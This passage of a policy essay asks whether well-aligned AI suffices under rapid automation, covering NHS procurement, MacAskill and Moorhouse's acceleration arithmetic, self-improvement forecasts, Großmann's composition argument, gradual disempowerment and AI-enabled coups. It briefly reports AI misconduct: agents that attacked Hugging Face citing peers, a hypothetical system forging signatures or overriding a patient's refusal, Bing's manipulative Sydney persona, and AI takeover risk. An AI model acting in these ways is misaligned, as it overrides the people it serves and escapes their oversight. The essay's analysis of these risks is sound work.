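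This is a good argument because it only requires politicians to want to keep their jobs, not to be kind. However, it depends heavily on what most voters want. If a fifth of households lost their main income while the rest enjoyed cheaper insurance and better medicine, the majority might sympathize but do very little. The argument also doesn't cover workers abroad, such as those in a Manila call centre, who can't vote in American elections. Barak himself says the argument holds only if democracy survives, and he takes seriously the possibility that AI will erode it.

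Voters can also force a response that is late or unwise. Barak worries that the reaction to AI may be more like the slow reaction to climate change than the quick reaction to COVID-19. If things go badly, he expects a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine, including wild swings between rushing AI into use and restricting it in a panic.

### What can wait for better AI

If far more capable AI will soon be available to help, that is a reason to put off problems that would take people years but that AI could solve quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is sometimes right. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, hiring more people now to search for drugs by hand has limited value. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later, since they expect it to come late.

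But some challenges arise before AI can deal with them. A group might use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country. Two years later, much better AI might be able to work out exactly how to restore the constitution, but it would belong to the group. Propaganda could pose the same problem if AI became good at misleading people before it became good at helping governments protect them.

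Some challenges have to be addressed well before they arrive. For example, AI companies still need human researchers, who could agree not to work for any company or government that crossed certain red lines. Once AI does the research, a walkout would stop very little, so the researchers can't wait for superhuman advice on how to organise.

Precedents are a common reason for this. Governments are now settling norms and laws on autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. Such choices can last a long time. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the last significant international agreement on outer space had lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.

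A clever adviser also can't do much about some delays. Political terms usually last years, so whoever is in office when transformative AI arrives will probably decide how the state uses it. Voters who want someone more responsible have to elect them before then. Building new institutions, negotiating treaties and educating officials also take years.

The final category is agreements that people can reach only while nobody knows who will gain. Suppose China and the United States are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them thinks it has a 20% chance of winning everything. A guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth would give it the same share on average, but the guarantee is much better, because the first fifth would keep its people safe and rich and the rest would add less. The other country could likewise prefer a guaranteed 80% to an 80% chance of everything. After the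 race, the winner would hold everything and have no incentive to share it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such a promise would be very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI could help. But the two countries would have to sign the deal before they knew who would win, and the tools for enforcing it might not exist until afterwards.

People can also prepare to defer decisions. Governments could agree to postpone irreversible steps, such as sending probes to settle other star systems, until they have better advice. They could collect the data that useful AI tools will need, train officials to use the tools, and decide who gets access. Developers could decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter ministers or challenge them. If change is very fast, getting good advice even a few months earlier could help a great deal.

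MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a more extreme future than this question does, with a century of technological progress in under a decade, and they argue from examples rather than measurements. The points about precedents and time lags also apply to much less extreme change. For example, even if AI only automates office work, a four-year term is long compared with the pace of change.

### The same AI in a hospital and a firm

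Suppose a supplier offers the same AI to a city hospital and a well-funded parcel company on the same Monday. The company wants it to settle claims for lost parcels. The managing director signs the contract on Tuesday, the AI reads old claims and writes software to connect itself to the payment system, and staff check its decisions for two weeks. By the end of the month, it settles most claims alone. Many real firms are slower, but little outside the company prevents this pace, and most mistakes cost no more than a refund.

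The hospital wants the AI to read chest X-rays and arrange whatever the patient needs next. England's National Health Service has tried a modest version of this with much simpler tools. In 2023 it started a £21 million programme for 66 of the trusts that run its hospitals, grouped into 12 regional networks. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the networks. Organisers expected signed contracts by November 2023, but the three networks the researchers studied most closely signed between four and ten months late. By June 2025, nearly two years after the launch, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools.

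Capable AI would have removed much of this delay. Members of the panels that chose the tools doubted their own knowledge of AI and struggled with the large volume of technical documents, which an AI adviser could have explained. Trusts had different imaging systems, so engineers often had to repeat the work of connecting the tool. Each trust also had its own approval forms, and many wouldn't or couldn't process another trust's. An AI could have written all the connecting software at once and filled in every trust's forms overnight.

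Other obstacles would have remained. The networks ran the purchase but could not legally sign contracts for their trusts. Some networks appointed a lead trust whose contract the others would adopt, while in other networks each trust did its own contracting. Unsuccessful suppliers disputed the decisions, sometimes with legal challenges, and better AI would help them write more challenges. Some committees that had to approve the tools met infrequently. The rules required a human to finish reading each scan before looking at the AI's result, which limits the time the AI can save.

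Consent was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Hospitals had no formal duty to tell patients about the tools, because humans still made every decision, and two networks had no plans to tell them. An AI that made the diagnosis itself would be harder to introduce without telling patients. Some senior clinicians were already asking who would be accountable if such a system missed a cancer.

Even after a hospital installs AI, delays at later steps can limit the benefit to patients. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, led a randomised trial of AI on more than 93,000 chest X-rays. It reports that moving abnormal scans to the front of the queue cut the typical wait for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. Patients with lung cancer still waited 44 days for a diagnosis, compared with 46 without the AI, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The report took only about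 two of those 46 days, so even an instant one could not have saved much more than that. The rest of the time went on telling the patient, booking a more detailed scan, finding a clinic slot and getting the specialists into one meeting.

The trial tested a tool that only reordered a queue. The AI in the example could also ring the patient, book the scan and find an hour when all the specialists are free, and the researchers want an AI alert to trigger such steps automatically. Automating these steps would probably save more time than faster reading. But the hospital would still have the same number of scanners and specialists, at least until somebody approved money for more.

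So the parcel company can dismiss its claims staff within the month, while the hospital is still waiting for a committee. This is a problem for the case for AI assistance, because firms like the company would cause much of the shock and public bodies like the hospital would have to deliver much of the help. The health service could avoid some of the delay by giving networks the power to sign and making every trust accept the same form before the better AI arrives. In one trust, approval came faster after the safety officer joined a project meeting to go through the documents.

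### Problems that need agreement

More intelligence solves problems that persist because nobody knows the answer or has the time to work it out. Aligned AI should be very good at finding drugs, translating forms, checking accounts and spotting households that a new rule would ruin. It helps much less when the answer is known but somebody with the right to refuse hasn't agreed to it, as with the trusts, which already knew that one contract would be quicker than several.

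Good alignment keeps these obstacles in place. A badly aligned system might forge a signature or ignore a patient's refusal to finish its task. Amodei points out that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done, so it has to wait for permission like everyone else. Most people would want it to wait, and a hospital's ability to say no to its software matters more than avoiding a few months' delay.

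Optimists reply that AI can also help people agree. Amodei hopes it will help citizens find common ground and compromise, though he is far less confident about this than about biology. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) provides some evidence from experiments with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that turns a group's opinions into a statement its members can support. The system outperformed human mediators at finding common ground, and groups were less divided afterwards. Participants liked the statements even more after the system revised them in response to criticism, but the revised versions tended to give minority views too much weight.

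Cheap mediation could let a town consult 50,000 people instead of 50. But endorsing a statement in an experiment doesn't oblige anyone to pay a tax or give up a job. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a higher-stakes use, in which rival governments send AI delegates to negotiate. The delegates could share secrets with each other, report only the final deal and forget everything else, so neither government would learn the other's secrets. That would help when both sides would gain from a deal but don't trust each other enough to find it.

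Aligned AI would help less in negotiations where one side does better without a deal. If a parcel company replaced its claims staff with AI, an AI mediator could probably find redundancy terms that both sides would accept. But the staff could no longer put pressure on the company by threatening to stop work, so the company would have much less reason to negotiate.

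## The view that too many irreversible decisions would come at once

Even with excellent AI advisers, people would still have to read the advice and decide, and they can make only so many careful decisions in a year. In a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly consider what happens if that limit stays the same while technology speeds up. They expect AI to do so much research that a century of new technology would arrive within a decade, bringing decisions about weapons, rights and property that would be hard to reverse. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because the AI systems would be doing the research people asked them to do.

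### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries, inventions and new beliefs of 1925 to 2025 all arriving in the ten years after 1925. Pilots would have flown nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. Thirty newly independent states would have written their constitutions within a year.

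People don't think, learn or negotiate faster because their laboratories do, and many institutions keep to a fixed timetable. When Pfizer announced the results of its COVID-19 vaccine trial in 2020, the American committee that had to consider them met almost a month later, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If every process had sped up tenfold, the same history would simply have taken a tenth of the time. Since some processes would not speed up, a fairer version of the thought experiment leaves the century at its normal length but has everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

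If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

The comparison is loose, because faster invention wouldn't have moved armies across Europe any sooner or made colonies independent within months. But politicians would have had the atomic bomb less than a year after learning about fission.

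### How the arithmetic works

The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. To compare this with AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse use trends up to early 2025 to estimate the number of AI workers of a given quality that companies could run.

Each year, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these trends were equivalent to increasing training computing power more than tenfold a year. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell about as fast. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power companies had for running models also grew about 2.5 times a year. Combined with the tenfold fall in running costs, this gives 25 times as many AI workers every year,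 which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small part of the research, but it matters once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity. In 2025 they thought parity was likely within two decades and might come well within one.

They then need to know how much faster technology improves when research effort grows. They use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

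g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here g is the rate at which technology improves, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. The 2.4 reflects that people find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of the technology level makes further progress about five times as hard.

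For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold. Because ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. A more exact calculation gives roughly a doubling every year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade.

Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this without AI improving itself. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity, that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and that computing power for running models doubles each year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (The text has ten *billion* at one point, but the yearly rate and their table give ten million.) They calculate that this would produce over 300 years' worth of progress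 in ten years.

### What the result depends on

A century's worth of progress in a decade would take ten doublings of research effort, and the conservative scenario has 23, so the growth rates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. For example, according to a footnote, halving the cost of running a model may take four times as much effective training, not twice as much. The current growth rate would then be about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold, which is still more than the scenario assumes.

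The conclusion is more sensitive to whether algorithms keep improving when training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that algorithmic advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms eventually add nothing unless the runs also get bigger. The conservative scenario would then have only the yearly doubling in computing power left, and research effort would grow about 1,000-fold, which is just about enough for a century in a decade. The paper also offers a less worrying explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making the runs larger. Researchers might find other kinds if the runs stopped growing.

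The most important assumption is that AI can do nearly all of the thinking in research. If people still had to do a tenth of every project themselves, each researcher could finish only ten times as many projects as before, even if AI did the rest instantly. By the formula, technology would then improve less than six times as fast, and progress would slow again as the easy ideas ran out. AI that can do *most* human work, as the question supposes, might still leave that tenth to people.

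### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how society handles it would greatly affect how good life is, now and in the future. The first on their list is a takeover by misaligned AI, which good alignment would prevent. Others are new destructive technologies, extreme concentration of power, ways to make one set of values permanent, the treatment of AI agents and digital minds, the ownership of space, competition that rewards recklessness, and damage to the way societies reason. They also include sharing the new wealth and dealing with discoveries that nobody has yet imagined.

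#### New weapons

A well-aligned AI would refuse to help a terrorist, but it might well help a defence ministry, which is usually a legitimate user making a legal request. If the ministries of several countries each got the better weapons they asked for, all of those countries could end up less safe.

Some of these weapons would be new, such as lethal drones the size of insects. Engineers can already build agile flying robots as small as a bumblebee, and one lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so a country could build such a force quickly and in secret. Other weapons would be existing types in far greater numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even a full nuclear exchange with today's arsenals would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but they think one would be much more likely if the arsenals were many times larger.

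Arsenals could grow that much if robots built the factories that make them. Suppose an automated factory can build another like itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories are doing this at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years, growing sixteenfold in a decade.

Purely defensive inventions can also be dangerous. If a nuclear power had missile defences that worked, it could attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might strike before the defences were ready. Normally the two governments might have ten or fifteen years to negotiate while engineers tested the system, but with a tenfold speed-up they would have little more than a year.

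Deaths in a war are permanent, and an arms race is hard to reverse. A treaty can reduce the number of weapons, but the designs remain, and neither side wants to disarm first.

#### Digital minds

Some future AI systems might be conscious, and if they were, how people treated them would matter morally. There is no agreed test for consciousness. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build vast numbers of AI systems before anybody knows whether those systems can suffer.

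They think commercial pressure would make it harder to tell whether AI systems have feelings. Customers want companions and assistants that seem to have feelings, so companies will build them whether or not the feelings are real. But companies also have a reason to train systems to deny having feelings, or to say that they enjoy serving people, because a product with rights would cause a lot of trouble. Alignment doesn't solve this problem, because a well-aligned system will deny being conscious if its developer intends it to, and its denial is then no evidence either way.

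Even if people knew that a system was conscious, they would have to decide which rights suit a being that can be copied, paused and restored from a file. Giving such beings no say in politics seems unfair, but if each running copy had one vote, whichever system copied itself fastest could win every election. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more sympathetic to modest protections, such as a right to hold property or to leave bad conditions permanently. They don't propose granting as many rights as possible, because some could help AI systems gain power over people.

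Mistakes about which AI systems are conscious would be hard to correct. If a country treated conscious systems as property for ten years, much of its economy would come to depend on them, as it does on factory-farmed animals, and their owners would resist any change. If it gave the vote to systems that were not conscious, it might need their votes to revoke that right.

#### Resources beyond Earth

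Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an industry that expanded into space could become far larger than all industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the first country or company to do this could turn a short technological lead into a permanent material one without attacking anybody. They compare this to the expansion of Russia, which used better military technology to increase its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land.

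Other star systems raise the same problem on a much larger scale. In less than a minute, the Sun emits enough energy, in principle, to send a one-kilogram probe towards each of the ten billion galaxies that people could ever reach. The authors think a star system would probably be easier to defend than to seize, in which case the first claims might last indefinitely.

They suggest requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Rules on resources within the Solar System could take effect at an agreed point, such as when the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. Such rules are easier to agree on now than later because no country has yet built a business or an army around these resources.

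Of the three challenges, space has the weakest connection to a sudden automation of office work. Cheap AI could design a rocket in a week, but somebody would still have to build and launch thousands of them. Governments would therefore have to deal with job losses among office workers long before they had to decide how to divide resources in space.

### Experiments, factories and trials

The formula counts only thinking as an input to research, but a chemist also needs a laboratory and a drug company needs patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this by assuming that thinking accounts for 70% of research, roughly labour's share of American research spending, and that laboratories and equipment don't grow at all. AI effort then has to jump about 80-fold at first instead of 21.5-fold, and afterwards grow 57% a year instead of 40%. That comes to about 7,400-fold over the decade, and they allow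 for 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario gives ten-million-fold, so it would fall short only if thinking accounted for little more than a third of research.

Another footnote, based on a suggestion from the economist Phil Trammell, weakens the case more. Once researchers have run all the experiments they can do in parallel, the remaining work has to be done in sequence, and extra researchers mostly wait for results. To model this, MacAskill and Moorhouse make progress rise with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of progress. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. This is more than ten times as fast, but they admit that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this version ignores that ideas get harder to find.

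The result is weaker still because research effort would only reach that level at the end of the decade. If research effort grew steadily, the average rate would be about 11%, or around 70 years of progress in ten years. That would still be an extraordinary shock, but the calculation shows that the forecast depends heavily on how much research has to happen in sequence, which nobody has measured for AI.

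MacAskill and Moorhouse have three replies to the general objection. Total progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow drug trials. When experiments are scarce, AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to plan the best ones and analyse the results. AI systems doing research could also have abilities no human has, such as expertise in dozens of fields at once.

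The second reply is convincing, because most laboratories get far less than they could out of each experiment. The first is less helpful than it looks. Even if progress made up mostly of theorems and software counted as a century's worth, it wouldn't bring a century's worth of grand challenges. Drone armies need factories, new pathogens need laboratory work, and asteroid mines need rockets. The challenges would all come at once only if physical research and industry sped up too.

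### Could the decisions wait?

A government short of time can postpone decisions that aren't urgent. For example, nobody has to decide this decade who owns other galaxies, and AI may be much better at helping with that decision by the time someone has to make it.

Postponing a decision only works if everybody involved waits. If one company started mining an asteroid while diplomats were still discussing the rules, the diplomats would have to take a working mine away from its owner instead of deciding who could open one. Delay also has consequences. A parliament that declined to discuss digital minds would in effect have chosen to treat them as property, because the law already treats software that way.

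The number of decisions may matter more than how hard each one is. A cabinet could probably handle a dispute over missile defence, a campaign for AI rights or a sudden fall in tax receipts if it faced only one of them. If it faced all three in the same spring, it would give most of its attention to missile defence and adopt whatever proposals someone had already drafted for the other two.

This is the best argument for the view as a whole, and it holds even if we don't get a full century of progress in a decade. A threefold acceleration would already overload ministers whose schedules are full. But the argument also suggests a fairly easy remedy, which is to write the drafts early. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves argue that we would lose little from a lot of preparation if the explosion never came.

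### Is AI progress speeding up?

The conservative scenario doesn't depend on AI improving itself, but the more dramatic ones do. If AI systems found better algorithms, the resulting systems might find still better ones, and so on, without extra chips. This feedback loop wouldn't necessarily lead to an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the 1959 Xerox 914 photocopier, which surely helped Xerox's engineers design the next one, but the effect was tiny and died out almost at once. In 2025 they thought there was about an even chance that AI's feedback loop would accelerate progress.

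Cunningham and colleagues have since tried to work out whether better AI would make AI improve faster and faster, even with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

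The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If that is right, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is itself very likely too high. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, not just on engineers' productivity.

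Their threshold is fairly uncertain, though. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research inputs grow at the same rate. One of the other estimates they list for algorithms is tenfold a year. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But research inputs have probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the threshold again. The safest conclusion is that the evidence doesn't show a self-sustaining acceleration, but the margin is small enough that better data could reverse that conclusion.

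The loop is also getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both figures come from companies reporting on their own products, and neither measures how quickly the next model gets better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the speed of the loop depends on how long an improvement takes to make research more productive. An idea that needs months of training and testing can't speed up research until that work is done.

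Forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 study by METR, the typical expert gave a 20% chance, and the typical skilled forecaster 8%, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

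People inside the companies now treat the possibility as worth studying. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their involvement is a reason to take the question seriously, though it doesn't make the answer more certain.

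If an acceleration comes, Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to be narrow at first. AI would improve rapidly in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software, mathematics and parts of chemistry, and much more slowly at messier work. Governments would then have to make many decisions about software and new materials in a short time, while clinics and construction sites changed at closer to their usual pace. Governments would face fewer decisions at once than MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, but the first ones could arrive sooner than officials who watch the wider economy would expect.

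## The view that well-aligned systems can still produce bad collective outcomes

Even if ministers had years to weigh every decision, AI systems that each served their users faithfully could still leave people worse off as a group. There are three arguments for this, and any one could be right even if the other two are wrong. First, competition can push aligned systems towards a result that none of their users wanted. Second, institutions might stop looking after people once they no longer need people's work. Third, a few people could use obedient AI to seize power, because they wouldn't need anybody else to cooperate.

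### Two insurers and a bad result

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that a market as a whole may not serve people well even if every AI system in it is aligned. He spends much of the paper disputing that alignment can be defined or guaranteed, but he grants that it can for this argument.

Suppose two rival insurers pay staff to review any claim their AI would refuse, and each makes a profit of 10 a year. If one drops the review, it saves on wages, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other, so it makes 13 and its rival makes 5. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other, and wrongly refused claims put people off buying insurance, so each makes 7. These numbers are illustrative.

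| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | 10 (rival 10) | 5 (rival 13) |
| **Firm drops review** | 13 (rival 5) | 7 (rival 7) |

The managers of each firm ask their AI what to do. Neither system has information about the rival's choice, but dropping the reviewers is more profitable either way. It raises a firm's profit from 10 to 13 if the rival keeps its reviewers, and from 5 to 7 if the rival drops them. Both systems therefore recommend dropping the reviewers, and each firm earns 7 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

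Both systems gave honest and correct advice. A good adviser would add that the firms would do better if both kept the review, but it can't control the rival. If it secretly kept the reviewers on, it would only cut its own firm's profit to 5.

Großmann argues that the systems were not necessarily misaligned just because nobody intended this result. If any bad outcome counts as misalignment, he says, the word no longer explains anything. He compares misalignment to negligence, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, that AI would have been aligned by the standards of 2000, whatever harm transformers did later.

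The experiments Großmann cites are less convincing than his logic. Shen and colleagues compared single AI systems with teams of them, using models trained to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The teams were better at reaching business goals but did worse on the constitution's ethical principles. De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent in a population a default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could drive the whole population to the opposite one. But Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The teams might only have exposed flaws the models already had.

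The same applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One of them gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, which shows conformity, but a well-aligned agent would have stopped.

### How much does AI add to an old problem?

Human managers face the insurers' dilemma too, and they had it long before AI. Real insurers also compete year after year, which gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose each firm keeps the review for as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. The firm that moves first then makes 13 for one year and 7 in every later year, instead of 10 every year. If it values next year's profit at a fraction *d* of this year's, keeping the review pays when

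10 ≥ 13(1 − *d*) + 7*d*

which means that *d* must be at least a half. Most firms are more patient than that. But if the rival takes two years to notice, *d* must be at least 0.71, and the arrangement would be much more fragile with twenty insurers than with two.

Regulation is simpler. If the regulator fines any firm more than 3 a year for dropping the review, each firm does better by keeping it, whatever its rival does. Both firms are then better off than they would be without the law.

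AI could still make such problems more common, because many institutions depend on certain tasks taking effort. For example, few people have sent planning offices detailed objections, because writing one took an evening. If everybody's assistant can write one in seconds, an office with the staff to read 50 letters might get 50,000. No objection would then get proper attention, even though each assistant had done exactly what its user wanted. Großmann suggests that AI developers and the affected institutions should respond to such floods together.

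Developers could also try to align whole groups of agents, but Großmann thinks the same problem would recur because the groups would still have to deal with other groups, institutions and changing incentives. He is probably right, but the same is true of people. Honest employees can make up a harmful company, and well-run companies can make up a harmful industry, which is why countries have competition law and environmental regulators. The composition argument shows that aligned AI would need similar rules, but not that a society with working regulators couldn't cope.

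Großmann considers the objection that alignment was only meant to prevent catastrophes. He replies that nobody can identify the catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes in a complex society can add up and cross a threshold. This is a reason to keep watching for trouble, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

### Why institutions look after people

A regulator will protect people from the insurers only if it has a reason to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken the reasons that institutions throughout society have to protect people.

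Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions working for them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also without trying, because economies, cultures and states can't function without human work and thought. They think this dependence matters more than the deliberate efforts, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

People are both the economy's workers and its customers. Consumer spending is around 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. A café's customers can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them wages. If AI did most of the work, labour's share of GDP would fall, people would have less to spend, and strikes would no longer hurt anyone.

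This need not make people poor. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or benefits but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford, even though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

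Ideas have always depended on people to spread them. A belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited how destructive beliefs could become. If AI systems write the stories, choose who sees them and learn from each other's output, a harmful idea could spread even if few people stayed healthy or took an interest in it.

Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies will now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. People were responsible for much of this spread, though, because they found Sydney fascinating.

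Culture also affects what people want from AI. Großmann points out that years of contact with AI agents may make people more willing to let them act independently. An AI system could then satisfy everybody's values partly because systems like it had changed those values.

States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to educate their populations and give them rights, and that it helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue. A rentier government can do without most people's taxes and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies and used AI to run its offices and police would be in a similar position.

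### How one loss leads to the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, markets and public opinion may not keep each other in line, because influence works equally well in both directions. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but for decades tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and the public's attitude to smoking.

Even when AI systems obey their users, attempts to repair one institution can also increase the burden on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays the money to clerks who have lost their jobs. This solves the immediate problem, but the clerks now depend on the government, which depends on the companies. If the companies ask for a lower tax, the clerks can't threaten to strike. They can vote, but by then they may get most of their news and advice from products the same companies sell. If the government regulates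 those products to protect the clerks, it gains more control over what voters hear.

### Would people let it happen?

The argument seems to depend on voters doing nothing. They would still have the vote when the trouble started, and Barak's argument that a democracy has to respond if AI hurts most of its voters applies here too.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might not act in time. Any rule that keeps humans in charge gives up some of the value AI could create, and the more it gives up, the more companies gain by getting around it. A country with strict rules could also fall behind countries without them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps. Voters may also be misled at first, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse only later, shortly before machines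 can do everything.

Owners look better placed than workers because their income comes from the AI. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes fast. The English landed aristocracy was very powerful at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since those entrepreneurs were also people, the example suggests that today's shareholders could lose out to tomorrow's, but it doesn't show that humans in general would lose power.

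I think the main difficulty arises when people want to take back a decision they have handed to AI. A well-aligned system would return it as soon as its user asked. But a company that went back to slow human judgement could lose its customers, and an army that did so could lose a war. Like the insurers, each user could take back control but have good reason not to. Escaping this depends on whether people can agree on rules that bind everyone, and aligned AI might help them do that. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI "delegates" to represent ordinary people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow.

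Some historical cases also count against the claim that influence depends on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from people's labour. But neither case fully tests the claim. Today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and Norway still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, run its ministries and serve in its army. No country has yet tried doing without its citizens' taxes, administrative work and military service all at once.

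Estimates of the likelihood are largely guesswork. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. They don't derive their own probability, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process. They do propose ways to measure it, such as the share of major corporate decisions AI makes and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. If those figures rose for years while voters still overturned unpopular policies, that would be evidence against the theory.

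### Would a slower arrival help?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote about gradual progress, so their argument doesn't depend on AI arriving suddenly. If AI took thirty years to arrive instead of three, companies would have the same reasons to replace people, and governments would have the same reasons to keep up with their rivals. Parents and firms might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would weaken people's position before the AI was ready.

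Extra time would help if people used it while they still had some leverage. A union could demand a permanent share of AI profits while a strike could still hurt employers, and voters could write that share into the constitution. People would also have longer to learn how the technology can mislead them, as they slowly did with spam and social media.

But slow change is easier to ignore. If half the office jobs in a country disappeared in three years, the unemployed would protest in huge numbers while the police and the army were still made up of humans. If those jobs declined by 2% a year, there might never be a protest of that size. A slower arrival gives people more chances to act, but they are less likely to take them, so on its own it would probably only delay the result.

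### Taking power without people

The coup argument assumes somebody with bad intentions, but a coup would also take much less time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers to follow orders, officials to process paperwork and workers to turn up, and that a coup fails if enough of them refuse.

A rough calculation shows how much the need for human cooperation protects a country from a plot. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers and each is 95% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If machines replace 95 of them, the chance that the other five all obey is about 77%. The true figures would differ, because real officers watch what the others do and a plot can survive a few refusals, but replacing officers with machines still leaves fewer people who could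 refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think company executives, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt this, even in established democracies. They describe three ways AI would help.

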